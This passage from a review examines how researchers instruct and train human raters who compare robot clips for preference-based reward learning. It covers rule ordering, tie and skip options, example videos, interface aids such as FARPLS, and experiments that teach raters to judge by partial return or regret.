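In pair 3 both poles reach the top, so the height rule gives a tie, and no other rule compares spinning with falling. The rater has to infer that falling after a balance beats spinning, because it beats barely moving, which beats spinning. This is easy for a single pair but harder when there are hundreds of clips to judge.

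In pair 4 the rules conflict. A spinning pole passes through the top on every turn, so it has swung higher than a pole that hangs still. A rater who takes height as the "first priority" literally will choose A, the spinning pole, especially because Muslimani and Taylor softened the spinning rule with "in general" and "usually". They almost certainly meant B, because the spinning rule describes this pair and would never change a rater's choice if height always came first. Their participants could ask the researcher in the room, but online raters would have had to guess, and many might have guessed the same way.

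What the rules lack is an order of priority: check for spinning before comparing heights. That needs one exception, because a pole that swings over the top once and then balances has succeeded. A complete version could read:

1. If only one pole is balanced at the end of the clip, prefer that clip.
2. Otherwise, if only one pole keeps spinning in full circles, prefer the other clip, even if its pole barely moves.
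3. Otherwise, prefer the clip in which the pole gets higher.
4. If the heights are about the same, prefer the pole that stays near its highest point for longer.
5. If you still see no difference, answer "equal".

This list gives the intended answer for all four pairs. It no longer needs a separate rule for falling, because a pole that has balanced has also reached the top.

The list still involves a choice that some people would dispute. Clips start from different positions, so one might show a pole falling from upright and another a pole climbing from the bottom to the horizontal. A rater following step 3 would choose the falling pole because it was higher, although the robot with the climbing pole is making better decisions. That amounts to judging by something close to partial return, while someone who judges by regret would choose the climbing pole. As a researcher settles more such cases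 in advance, the labels increasingly reflect the researcher's preferences instead of the rater's.

A researcher can write out a handful of awkward pairs like these in a few minutes, before recruiting anyone. Two colleagues who answer them separately from the same instructions will quickly find rules that conflict.

### "Equal", "cannot tell" and "skip"

Raters also need to know what to do when they have no preference. Christiano and colleagues gave their raters a "tie" button for clips that looked about the same and a "can't tell" button for clips they did not understand or found hard to evaluate.

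A "tie" enters the data as half a vote for each clip, which pulls the two predicted partial returns together, while "can't tell" adds no label. A rater who answers "tie" to mean "I have no idea" therefore makes the reward model less accurate. If the model correctly scores clip A 2 points higher than clip B, the confused rater's "tie" pushes that difference down about three times as hard as a label for A would push it up.

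Many studies do not clearly separate ties from indecision. In *Preference Transformer* and *Uni-RLHF*, raters who could not decide chose the neutral answer, which counted as a tie. Muslimani and Taylor do not mention a separate button for confusion.

Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, added a "skip" button after real people had trouble comparing clips. Their method trains a reward model on earlier tasks so that it can learn a new one from very few labels. It chose pairs on which reward models disagreed, but the clips in these pairs often looked identical to a human and might differ only by a slight change in the robot's joints. With so few labels, a careless guess could do a lot of harm, so Hejna and Sadigh asked users to skip any pair they could not judge. They also mixed in more randomly chosen pairs, which tend to be easier.

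Each skip counted towards the total number of questions. In a test with a simulated reaching arm, four users each gave 48 answers per policy. The policies performed well when at least about 75% of a user's answers matched the true reward, but performance began to decline below that level. Four people are too few to establish the threshold precisely, and all of them knew robot learning. Hejna and Sadigh explain why skipping is useful, but they did not run a version without the button, so they could not measure how much it helps.

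A rough calculation supports them. By the earlier formula for random errors, a label from a rater who is right 60% of the time carries only 0.03 bits, so skipping it loses almost no information. The *DAPPER* results also suggest that people know when they would be guessing.

Unfortunately, "skip" means different things in different studies:

| Study | Answer | When to use it | What happens to the pair |
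|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Tie | The clips look about the same | Half a vote each |
| Christiano and colleagues | Can't tell | The rater doesn't understand the clip or finds it hard to evaluate | Dropped |
| Metcalf and colleagues | Cannot tell | The rater is unable to label the pair | Dropped if the majority chose it |
| Muslimani and Taylor | Equally preferable | The behaviour is identical | Half a vote each |
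| *Uni-RLHF* | Equal | The rules don't decide | Half a vote each |
| Hejna and Sadigh | Skip | The rater can't decide | No label, but it uses up a question |
| Lee and colleagues (scripted teacher) | Skip | Neither clip shows the desired behaviour | Dropped |

*To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) follows the convention that Lee and colleagues set. It discards a pair when both clips score too low and labels a pair "equal" when the clips are nearly indistinguishable. The scripted teacher in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023) instead skips a pair when the two rewards are close, whether the clips are good or bad.

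A human rater told only "you may skip" could adopt any of these meanings. Skipping whenever both robots fail would discard the pairs that the comparison rules are meant to settle. The loss may be modest, since existing algorithms coped well with Lee and colleagues' skipping teacher, but it is easy to avoid. The instructions can tell raters to answer "equal" when they understand both clips and neither is better, to skip when they can't see or follow what happens, and to apply the rules when both robots fail.

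### Whether the rules should change as the robot improves

Raters can use some rules to decide most pairs at the start but few or none later. For example, once both poles are balanced, it no longer helps to ask which one swung higher. Something similar may have happened to Metcalf and colleagues' raters. In the last round, ties were about as common as clear preferences for walking and running. The descriptions may have given raters no reason to choose between two decent gaits, but the clips may also have been equally good.

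Giving raters new rules for each stage can produce contradictory data, because the reward model learns from old and new labels together. Suppose a researcher begins with "movement to the right comes first" and later switches to "standing upright comes first". Raters would at first prefer a robot that tumbles forwards to one that stands still, then later prefer the opposite, and the reward model would have to fit both sets of labels. The conflict would look like rater error even though the raters had followed the rules correctly.

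Adding a tiebreaker at the bottom of the list is much safer. If the new rule applies only to clips that tie on all the old rules, every earlier choice between two clips is still valid. At worst, some pairs that raters once called equal would now have a winner.

A researcher can often avoid revising the instructions by ordering the rules according to the stages of the task. *Preference Transformer* did this for a robot arm that had to pick up an object and move it. Raters first looked at which arm caught the object, and if the two were about equal on that, at how far the object had moved. While the arm can barely grasp, raters can decide most pairs by the first rule. Once it grasps reliably, they mostly use the second. As Hejna and Sadigh point out, people can't give useful feedback on where an arm puts a block until the arm has learned to pick it up, so including the later rules from the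 start does no harm.

Instructions may mainly need to update what raters believe about the robot's abilities. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* reports a human study in which people's beliefs about the agent's abilities significantly affected their preferences, and simple interventions changed those beliefs. In the paper's simulations, raters often did worse when they assumed the agent would act perfectly from then on.

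When a clip ends with the pole rushing towards the top, raters will like it only if they expect the robot to catch the pole. Early in training the pole usually overshoots, but later the robot may catch it. A researcher could therefore add a sentence to the instructions before each round, such as "the robot can now swing the pole up but rarely keeps it there".

By contrast, Christiano and colleagues asked contractors to judge only what they saw, which discourages such forecasts. Their rule is simpler and never needs updating, but it doesn't help raters judge a clip that stops just before the outcome is clear. None of these studies compared raters who received updates with raters who kept the same instructions.

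## Example videos of success and failure

Raters who have only written rules must imagine what the described behavior looks like on screen. Researchers can show them example videos, as Muslimani and Taylor did with clips of success and failure.

### What a clip can teach that a sentence can't

Raters need to understand what a video shows before they can judge it. *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions* (Diehl, Tsoi and colleagues, 2026) asked 80 people to rate a robot that leads a person through a warehouse. The videos showed the scene from above, with a blue arrow for the robot, a red arrow for the person following it and a green rectangle for the goal. Participants first watched an example video to get used to this view. A written key can explain the arrows, but the video also shows how the robot turns and how far behind the person walks.

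Clips also show how fast things happen. In one of the driving tasks in *Uni-RLHF*, a clip covers 50 time steps of a tenth of a second each, and the video runs at 15 frames per second. If each frame shows one step, five seconds of driving play in 3.3 seconds, so the cars appear to move 1.5 times too fast. Raters may call a tie when speeds differ by less than 0.2 metres per second, a difference that adds up to one metre over the clip. Few people could picture that gap from the rule, but a single example would show it.

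It is often hard to define the threshold for success in words. Raters comparing clips of a robot hand turning a pen are told to prefer a clip in which the hand has "almost aligned" the pen with a target, which they could take to mean within 5 degrees or within 20. Some criteria are much vaguer. *Hand-centric Human-to-Robot Trajectory Transfer* (2026) had ten people compare robot clips partly by their "suitability as high-quality data for intelligent robotic agents". Someone who has never trained a robot can't know what suitable data look like.

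Raters also need to know how good and how bad the clips will get. Kharyal and colleagues described this range in words for a hopping robot. The worst clips showed it falling over immediately, better ones showed it standing briefly or managing one hop, and the best showed several hops in a row. That works when raters can count hops, but a smooth movement or a long path is harder to describe.

### What raters miss without help

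In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) studied how people compare clips of a simulated robot arm that picks up a can and puts it in a bin. They began with 12 people, most of whom knew little about robotics. Each person labelled 36 pairs, then watched a recording of their own screen and explained how they decided.

Some participants based their criteria on too few clips. One at first thought the robot must not knock the can over, because it probably couldn't grab a fallen can. After seeing the robot push a can down and grab it anyway, this participant changed how much collisions mattered, so their early and late labels followed different standards. Others couldn't tell whether a path was long because they didn't know how long paths usually were. Participants also missed details, such as a light bump between the can and the table.

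Example videos could have prevented some of these problems. A clip of the arm recovering a fallen can would have corrected the false belief, and clips of a short and a long path would have shown the range of path lengths. But examples would not have helped participants judge contact force, because it isn't visible in the video.

Lyu and colleagues then built FARPLS, an interface that helps raters while they label. It uses 636 successful clips and calculates 11 features for each, such as collisions, path length and smoothness. The program groups similar clips and starts with pairs from groups the rater has not yet seen. Raters can use buttons to jump to key moments, such as a collision, and charts show how unusual a clip is compared with the rest. About once every ten pairs, the program repeats an earlier pair. It displays praise if the rater gives the same answer and suggests a break if the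 answer has changed.

In a test with another 42 people, half used FARPLS and half used a plain interface with two videos and a progress bar. A host explained the task to both groups. Each person labelled 105 different pairs plus ten repeats.

| Measure | Plain interface | FARPLS | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer on repeated pairs | 79% | 89% | Yes |
| Total labelling time | 1,350 seconds | 1,877 seconds | Yes |
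| Easy to establish criteria (1–7) | 4.67 | 5.62 | Yes |
| Criteria cover new situations (1–7) | 3.86 | 5.05 | Yes |
| Confidence in own labels (1–7) | 4.81 | 5.29 | No |
| Mental effort (1–7) | 3.28 | 3.00 | No |
| May overlook important details (1–7) | 4.00 | 3.90 | No |

The interviews showed that 18 of the 21 raters in the plain-interface group had not considered power use and 14 had not considered contact force, which is unsurprising since neither is visible. But eight had also overlooked the angle between the can and the gripper, seven had overlooked speed, and seven had overlooked the position of the grasp. None had overlooked collisions. Yet this group was no more worried about missing details than the FARPLS group. Raters who don't know what they are missing are unlikely to ask about it, so inviting questions before labelling is probably not enough.

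The gain in consistency is harder to interpret. If raters had only two possible answers and made independent random errors, 79% agreement with their own earlier answers would correspond to an error rate of about 12%, and 89% to about 6%. But repeated pairs don't reveal misunderstandings, and Lyu and colleagues had no reference labels to detect them. They also did not train a reward model on the labels. Only the FARPLS group received messages about its consistency, so the messages may have raised the score even if the buttons and charts had no effect.

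Most of this help is also available only during labelling. Raters can click a button to see a collision again, so they don't have to remember what one looks like from examples they watched beforehand. The order of the pairs is the part of FARPLS most like preparation, because it shows raters different kinds of behaviour early on. Participants rated this ordering 6.24 out of 7 for helping them get to know the situations and set their criteria, but Lyu and colleagues did not test it separately.

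A researcher could show raters such a varied set before labelling starts, so that they change their minds before their answers count. Lyu and colleagues suggest training as one way to make raters less overconfident, but leave it for future work.

### Crowd labels with and without examples

*Uni-RLHF* includes a more direct test of examples. Its researchers hired about 100 crowd workers with no experience in reinforcement learning or robotics research. For each task, the researchers labelled five examples and wrote a detailed analysis of them for the workers.

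They tested this preparation on a simulated driving task in which a car turns left at an intersection and merges into a particular lane. The researchers first labelled 300 segments as a reference. Five crowd workers then annotated 100 trajectories each in three settings:

- **Description only.** The workers saw the task description.
- **Examples added.** They also saw the five labelled examples with the analysis.
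- **Filters added.** The researchers also discarded labels from work that fell below an accuracy threshold on a small set of expert-labelled data.

Each addition "significantly improved annotation accuracy", and with all three the labels agreed with the experts' 98% of the time. The paper shows the results for the first two settings in a chart but gives no figures for them in the text, and it doesn't name a statistical test.

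The 98% figure doesn't measure the effect of the examples, because the filters removed some of the worst labels. The fairer comparison is between the description alone and the description with examples. Accuracy rose there too, but the examples may not be the only reason:

- If the same five people worked through the settings in order, they had already had a lot of practice by the time they saw the examples. It is unclear whether they were the same people.
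- The total of 300 reference segments suggests that each setting may have used a different batch of 100. In that case the second batch could simply have been easier.
- The examples came with an expert's analysis, which might have helped just as much without the videos.
- The same experts provided the examples and the reference labels, so workers could have scored better by copying the experts' tastes. This is less of a concern for driving, where the rules settle most pairs by crashes, finishes and speed.

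The result comes from only five workers and one task, so we can also infer little from it about how much examples would help with a walking robot or a robotic arm. Still, it is reasonable evidence that examples with explanations help newcomers label as an expert would.

The policy trained on labels from the full process also drove better, completing 70% of left turns, compared with 53% for a policy trained on a hand-designed reward and 52% for one trained on a scripted teacher's labels. In one recorded turn, the car trained on the hand-designed reward braked too late and hit the car in front, while the car trained on human labels stopped and waited. The researchers report no results for a policy trained on description-only labels, so we can't tell how much the examples contributed to the better driving.

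### Choosing the examples

A brief search found no study that varied the example videos shown to raters of robot clips, such as by comparing one example with five, or clear failures with near misses. Researchers therefore have to choose examples based on the logic of the task and what earlier studies did.

Raters need more help with borderline cases, such as a can that lands on the rim of the bin, than with clear successes and failures, which most people could recognize without examples. Watching a near miss and a bare success one after the other helps raters see what separates success from failure. Early in training, when the robot rarely gets close, two failures of different quality will be more useful to them.

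Raters have to compare clips, so a labelled pair of example clips shows them the task they will do. Each pair also needs a written reason for its label, because the two clips usually differ in several ways. Suppose an example shows a fast car that completes its turn and a slow car that runs off the road, with the fast car marked as better. Raters can't tell whether it was preferred for its speed or for staying on the road. A better example pairs a slow car that completes the turn with a fast car that runs off the road. If the slow car is marked as better, speed can't be the reason, and one written sentence can confirm that safety comes first.

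*Uni-RLHF* used five examples per task, while Diehl and colleagues used one, which only had to explain the camera view. A sensible minimum is one example for each rule that raters might misread. The left-turn task has rules for finishing, for crashing or leaving the road, for speed and for ties, so five pairs could cover them all with one to spare. Watching five pairs of 3.3-second clips takes about 33 seconds, so raters probably spend more time reading than watching. For Atari games, the researchers asked raters to watch a video of the game and then play it for at least ten minutes.

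**Viewpoint.** The examples should normally use the same camera as the clips that raters will label, partly so that raters get used to that view. A second camera can help when an event is hard to see. All 12 participants in the first study by Lyu and colleagues preferred the front view, so the researchers used it for the main videos. For key moments, they used whichever camera showed the event best, such as an overhead camera to show how close the can came to the table's edge. An example could show a light bump from the best angle and then again from the front, so that raters learn which small movement to look for. If the bump can't be seen from the front at all, the researcher should move the camera or drop the criterion.

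### When no robot can do the task yet

It is easy to film a success when a trained agent already exists. For its driving tasks, *Uni-RLHF* used ordinary reinforcement learning to train an agent that succeeded at least 95% of the time. That isn't an option for behaviour with no ready reward function, such as the repeated front flips that a simulated walker learned from 200 human answers in the same paper. A project like that starts with no successful agent to film.

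One way to make example videos is to have a person control the robot. Of the 636 successful clips that Lyu and colleagues used, 416 came from human demonstrations and 220 from programs. The collection they drew on also included 100 failed human attempts, each paired with a success, which would make good examples. But human operators have their own habits, and if the only example is slow and hesitant, raters may think slowness is part of the goal.

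A person can hardly steer a two-legged robot through a front flip by hand, so researchers could instead show raters a human gymnast, an animation or a different robot. Such a clip conveys the idea of the movement but not what it looks like on the robot being rated, so raters need to know that it is a stand-in.

Researchers can also edit a recording to make a robot look more competent. Diehl and colleagues did this to test a model of how people judge robots, not to prepare raters. They took clips in which the robot seemed incompetent and changed its path so that it headed for the goal. In one half of the study, the average competence rating rose from 1.96 to 3.59 out of 5.

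Editing can also produce movements that the robot could never make. Diehl and colleagues changed the robot's position and rotation independently, so in some clips it moved towards the goal without fully facing it, although this type of robot can't move freely in every direction. Raters who learned from such a clip might mark down a real robot for turning before it moves. The person following the robot kept to the original path, so in some clips a growing gap opened up between them. In one of the 20 scenarios, the robot headed towards a wall.

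If none of these options works, the researcher can start with failures of varying quality and add a success once the robot achieves one. Raters may become stricter after they see it, so the new example should illustrate the existing rules rather than introduce a new standard. Clips from one project can also serve as examples for the next group of raters.

Raters should know that the success clip, whatever its source, shows the goal and not what the robot can do now, so that they don't overestimate the robot.

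### When raters expect a copy of the example

The main danger of example videos is that raters mark down good behaviour because it looks different from the example. If the only success clip shows an arm gripping an upright can from above, raters may penalise an arm that tips the can over and picks it up safely from the side.

Raters who favor the method shown in the example can mislabel many comparisons. Suppose 70% of successful clips use that method, 30% use another, and the two are equally good on average. Then 42% of random pairs of successes (2 × 0.7 × 0.3) contain one clip of each kind. Raters who always choose the familiar method will be wrong on half of those pairs, or 21% of all comparisons between successes. The raters share these errors because they all watched the same example, and the robot will learn to avoid a good way of doing the task.

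There is little direct evidence on how often this happens. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) found a loosely related pattern when participants rated the cuteness of a cute robot and a normal one. The cute robot averaged 4.29 among those who saw it second and 3.71 among those who saw it first. The normal robot averaged 2.43 when it came second and 3.14 when it came first. The researchers suspect that people used the first robot as a baseline for the second. In the same way, a decent clip might look worse to raters who have just watched a perfect one. But the averages and their spread fit groups of only seven people, so the differences could be chance, and judging cuteness is not much like judging whether a robot did its job.

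The obvious remedy is to show varied examples. Raters could watch two successes that use different methods, with a note that they are equally good, followed by a pair in which the less familiar method is rated higher because it was carried out better. Raters are more likely to work out what makes the examples successful if the examples have nothing else in common. Demonstrations by several people are useful because different operators tend to solve the same task in different ways.

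The researcher first has to decide which differences don't matter. Tipping the can over is harmless only if it is sealed. If it is open, marking an upright can and a tipped one "equally good" would teach raters the wrong lesson. Varied examples also take longer to find, especially when the robot has succeeded only once or twice.

Researchers can also check the finished labels for fixation. They can look at pairs of successes that are equally good by their standard, where only one uses the method from the example. Raters should choose that one about half the time. If they choose it far more often, they have probably learned from the example to prefer its method, which the researchers did not intend.

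## Practice rounds, with and without feedback

A practice round can teach raters to use the interface or to judge the clips. Raters can learn the interface just by trying it, but to teach them judgement, researchers have to tell them which of their practice answers were wrong, so they need correct answers to compare against.

### Practice with the interface

Robot studies mostly describe practice with the interface. Muslimani and Taylor, for example, offered such practice and mention no feedback on the answers. In *Residual Reward Models*, volunteers pressed the left or right arrow to choose a clip and the space bar for a tie. Lyu and colleagues let the participants in their first study get familiar with the task and the labelling system before starting on the 36 pairs.

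Some studies have no right answers to teach. In *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning* (2019), participants wrote traffic rules for a mobile robot and later chose between pairs of paths on a map. They watched a video about the interface, went through a training phase and then drove the simulated robot themselves. The researchers wanted each person's own rules, so they could not have marked any answers wrong. Driving the robot may still have taught participants something about how it moves.

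A researcher can ask raters to say aloud which clip they prefer and compare their answers with what the program recorded. This can reveal mistakes in using the interface without requiring the researcher to judge anyone's choices, but it won't show whether raters have misunderstood the goal.

### Why one pair can have two right answers

Before giving feedback on judgement, researchers have to decide what makes one clip better than another. Partial return and regret can give opposite answers for the same pair. For a segment σ, they are:

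partial return(σ) = Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

regret(σ) = Σₜ [V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ)]

Here r is the reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ and ending up in state sₜ₊₁. V\*(s) is the highest total reward an agent can expect from state s onwards, and Q\*(s, a) is the highest total it can expect if it takes action a first. The difference between them is the cost of choosing a instead of the best action. If nothing in the task depends on chance and future rewards count in full, the sum simplifies to:

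regret(σ) = V\*(start) − [partial return(σ) + V\*(end)]

Regret is then the best total available at the start of the segment minus the best total still possible at its end.

Suppose a van stands on a straight road, six moves from its destination. Moving onto a plain square costs 1 point, and moving onto the destination earns 50 and ends the trip. The next square in the wrong direction holds a coin worth 1 point, which cancels the cost of moving there and stays in place afterwards. The best plan is to drive straight to the destination, for a total of 50 − 5 = 45. Here are two three-move paths:

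| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Moves | Onto the coin, then two squares further away | Three squares towards the destination |
| Partial return | −2 | −3 |
| Best score still to come | 43 | 48 |
| Best possible final score | 41 | 45 |
| Regret | 4 | 0 |

Path A has the higher partial return because the van picked up a coin, but Path B has the lower regret because the van made no mistakes. If raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, a rater who judges by partial return has a 73% chance of choosing A, compared with 2% for one who judges by regret.

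Knox and colleagues proposed the regret model in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) and found that it matched people's preferences better than partial return did. In one of their examples, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and another shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because the car hasn't hit anything yet, but most people would probably prefer the second.

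Most algorithms still assume partial return, as *SP3O* (2026) points out. If raters judge by regret instead, the algorithm misinterprets their labels. Researchers can fix this by changing the algorithm's assumption or by training raters to judge by partial return.

### Teaching raters to follow a rule

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried teaching the raters. A revised version appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

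The participants, recruited online in the United States, compared paths in a delivery game much like the example above. The game also had roadblocks, brick roads that took away twice as many points as plain ones, and sheep that took away 50 points and ended the trip. Everyone learned what each object was worth and drove the van on maps that introduced one or two ideas at a time.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues randomly assigned people to learn partial return, to learn regret or to join a control group, until each group had 10 people who had passed checks of understanding and attention. The two taught groups then went through these steps:

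1. They learned to compute a score. The partial-return group worked out the "score so far" for three paths and got feedback on the answers. The regret group also learned the "biggest possible score increase", which is V\* at the end of the path, and the "biggest possible final score", which adds the two together. They did three exercises with feedback on each of these.
2. They compared six pairs of paths without any guidance.
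3. They learned the rule, which was to choose the path with the higher score so far or the higher possible final score, and went through a detailed example.
4. They compared six more pairs with feedback. Even after a correct answer, they saw an explanation of why one path was better.
5. They learned how not to choose. The partial-return group learned to ignore how well the van might do later, and the regret group learned not to pick a path merely for its higher score so far.
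6. They compared another six pairs with feedback.
7. They labelled 50 real pairs on a new map, without feedback.

The regret group didn't have to compute V\* for the starting square, because both paths in a pair began there and the term cancelled out.

The control group learned the rewards and saw an explanation of the score so far, but had no exercises in computing it and no rule for choosing. All three groups labelled the same 500 pairs, with each person labelling 50.

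Both taught groups also practised on the same pairs, including some with equal partial returns, some on which the two rules agreed and some on which they conflicted. When the rules conflicted, one group's right answer was the other's wrong answer. These pairs are especially useful for practice because a rater following the wrong rule could still answer correctly on every pair where the rules agreed.

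### How the labels changed

The training brought people's answers closer to either rule (p < 0.01 for both). The table shows how often answers matched each rule in this experiment and in two others described below.

| Experiment | Rule | Control group | Group steered towards the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, same game | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
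| | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

In all three experiments, the control groups' answers matched regret more often than partial return. This fits the earlier finding that people tend to judge by something like regret, so regret training had less to change. In the first experiment, it raised agreement with regret by 6.6 percentage points, or about three answers in 50 per person.

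The p-values probably overstate how certain the results are. The test treated each label as a separate observation, although each group's labels came from only 10 people. Someone who misunderstands the rule will get many pairs wrong, so 50 labels from one person are much weaker evidence than one label each from 50 people.

It is also unclear which part of the training worked. Both taught groups had exercises, a rule, an example, feedback and a warning about what to ignore. They also answered a different question from the control group during the real comparisons. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while the partial-return group saw "which path has the highest score so far?" The partial-return group was therefore reminded of the rule 50 times, which may explain some of the improvement. To measure the effect of feedback, researchers would need another group that got the same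 practice pairs, rule and question but never learned which answers were right.

### Why better labels didn't always give better rewards

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then tested whether the labels were more useful for learning. They split each group's labels into training sets of various sizes, learned a reward function from each set and computed the best policy for that function. They counted a policy as near-optimal if it scored above 0.9 on a scale where random driving scores 0 and perfect driving 1.

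Labels from raters trained on regret led to near-optimal driving more often than the control group's labels did. Training on partial return had the opposite effect, even though the trained raters' labels matched the partial return rule much better than the control group's.

The likely cause is a weakness in learning from partial return. If the reward model adds 2 points to every move, two three-move paths each gain 6 points. The difference between them stays the same, so the model fits the labels equally well. But driving on a plain road now earns 1 point instead of losing 1, and the van does better by driving forever than by finishing. An endless drive would be worth 1,000 points at the study's discount factor of 0.999, compared with 52 for moving onto the destination.

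This mistake can show up only in pairs whose paths differ in length. If one path ends after a single move, it gains 2 points while a three-move path gains 6, and the labels may no longer fit. One path ended early in 72 of the 500 pairs. But most of the 500 came from random moves, and evidently too few of them could reveal the mistake. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added 50 computer-labelled pairs in which one van reached the destination early, learning from partial return improved for every group.

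Training raters can't make up for information that is missing from the pairs. This particular problem may matter less for robots, because many simulated robot tasks run for a fixed time. Adding the same amount to the reward at every step then doesn't change which behaviour is best.

Oddly, the partial-return method learned good rewards from the labels of people trained on regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) offers a possible explanation. If raters judge by regret but the method assumes partial return, it learns how much worse each action is than the best one. This can still be a good guide to action, though it isn't the task's real reward.

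### Using the rule in a new game

Researchers would hardly need raters if they already had the right reward for their task, so a more realistic plan is to train people on a task with known answers and then have them label a new task.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this with new groups of 10. Participants had the same training in the delivery game, then learned a second game in which a spaceship had to reach Earth. The second game had a different-looking map and different point values. For example, an ordinary move lost 5 points and crossing an asteroid field lost 15. Participants learned these values before labelling, but did not practise the rule again.

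Partial-return training carried over well, with 86% of answers matching the rule, compared with 60% in the control group. Regret training did not change how often answers matched the regret rule. Reward learning improved for both rules. The improvement is hard to explain for regret, since the labels were no closer to the rule. The regret group may have made its errors on less important pairs, but with 10 people per group the improvement could also be due to chance.

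Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the regret group was tired. This group found it harder to stay focused, rating the difficulty at 2.4 on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult), compared with 1.2 for the partial-return group. They also rated their own ability to work out the score lower, at 4.6 out of 7 compared with 6.0. Both differences were significant, but the groups had not differed significantly on either question when participants stayed in the same game.

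A rating of 2.4 is still fairly easy, so fatigue is probably not the only cause. A person can find the score so far by adding up the moves on the screen, but to find the best possible final score they have to plan the best route across an unfamiliar map. The control group also already matched regret 73% of the time, which left less room for improvement. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest teaching regret as a quick intuitive judgement instead of a calculation, but did not test this.

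### What the practice costs, and what a practice score is worth

People took about twice as long when they learned a rule. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues aimed to pay $15 an hour, and paid $7.50 for the training experiment and $3.75 for one without training, which implies about 30 minutes instead of 15. The extra 15 minutes is a lot for someone who labels only 50 pairs, but it matters much less if they label 1,000.

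Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that practice scores did not predict how closely raters in the regret group followed the rule afterwards. The correlation between each person's score on the last six practice pairs and how often they followed the rule on the 50 real pairs was −0.137 (p = 0.706). The researchers could not calculate a correlation for the partial-return group because everyone in it had the same practice score.

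This is weak evidence that practice scores are useless. With 10 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.5, and with only six pairs, one mistake changes a person's score by 17 percentage points. But the partial-return result does show a problem with short tests. All 10 people did equally well at the end of practice, yet about a quarter of the group's real answers did not match the rule.

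### Changing only the question

Rewording the question is much cheaper than training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues gave three groups of nine people the same introduction as the control group in the training experiment and changed only what they asked about each pair:

| Aim | Question |
|---|---|
| No particular rule | "Which path do you prefer?" |
| Partial return | "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" |
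| Regret | "Which path reflects better decision-making?" |

They chose the last two questions by voting among themselves. Other candidates included "Which path is more likely to be taken by an expert?"

The effect was small, and significant only for partial return (p < 0.05). The "immediate outcomes" question raised agreement with partial return by about 10 percentage points, roughly half as much as the full training did, without taking extra time. The "decision-making" question had little effect, perhaps because people were already judging by something close to regret. Reward learning improved with both questions.

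A follow-up added tunnels to the game's map, and a van that entered one came out of another at random. Taking a tunnel was worth the risk when the van was far from the destination, but when it was close, it was more likely to come out farther away.

Chance makes it possible to separate a good decision from a good result. Suppose a van near the destination enters a tunnel and happens to come out even closer. By regret, this was a mistake, because entering the tunnel was a bad bet. A third rule, called change in expected return, includes the luck:

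change in expected return(σ) = partial return(σ) + V\*(end) − V\*(start)

The lucky van did well by this rule because it ended up in a better position. Without chance events, the rule always ranks paths in the same order as regret.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked each group of ten people one of three questions: the neutral question, the "decision-making" question or "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which they chose to encourage the change-in-expected-return rule. Neither of the last two questions significantly moved answers towards its intended rule, but the "start with" question significantly moved them towards regret. With the "decision-making" question, 61% of answers matched regret, compared with 66% for the neutral question. Reward learning improved for change in expected return, but the results for regret were mixed.

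The people who wrote these questions knew the theory well but still could not predict how participants would respond, so anyone who rewords a question should test it on a few pairs where the rules conflict before using it for a whole dataset.

### Where right answers for robot clips could come from

All of these experiments used grid worlds. Most paths had three moves, participants knew what every square was worth, and a program could compute the right answer to every practice pair. Raters of robot clips watch continuous movement and usually have no numbers to add up. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues name robotics as a field for future tests.

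Researchers would need another source of right answers for practice on robot clips. In simulated tasks they could use the handwritten reward function, but feedback based on it would sometimes have taught the volunteers in *Residual Reward Models* to prefer clumsy movement. A safer approach would be to use only pairs in which one clip has a clearly higher reward and also looks clearly better.

Regret is harder to use because researchers need to know the best possible result from each state. They could estimate that result from a well-trained agent, but only for a task that a robot has already learned. Raters would then have to apply the rule to a different task, where regret training had no effect on the labels.

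Papers also disagree somewhat about what raters should assume happens after a clip ends. Regret assumes the best possible behaviour from then on. *SP3O* instead assumes that raters can tell how the current robot is likely to continue. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) adds the partial return to a value for the final state, and that value need not assume perfect play. So the same feedback on a clip that ends with the pole rushing towards the top could be right for a skilled robot but wrong for a beginner.

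The task's designer could also supply the answers for practice pairs. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025), the designer of a drone's reward function compared 1,064 pairs of simulated flights and gave a usable answer for 1,000 of them. Labelling and training together took 4 hours and 43 minutes, or about 16 seconds per pair. At that speed, 12 practice pairs would take about three minutes. But one designer's answers may reflect personal taste, so it would be sensible to have a colleague label the same pairs separately and drop any they disagree on.

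Votes from several people would depend less on one person's taste. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to judge robot behaviour, describes RoboArena, which combines people's double-blind comparisons into a ranking of robot policies. To mark practice answers, researchers would need votes on the specific pairs they want to use as well as the ranking, because a good policy can still produce a bad clip. A learned reward model could label practice pairs without more human votes, but it may have learned earlier raters' mistakes and would pass them on to new raters.

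Written comparison rules, when they exist, are probably the best source of feedback for practice rounds. For the cart-pole task, a researcher could show a pole that balances briefly and then falls next to one that barely moves. If a rater chooses the pole that barely moves, the feedback can cite the rule that applies. This corrects a misreading of the instructions without requiring a numerical reward. Researchers should leave out pairs on which the rules conflict until someone has fixed the rules.

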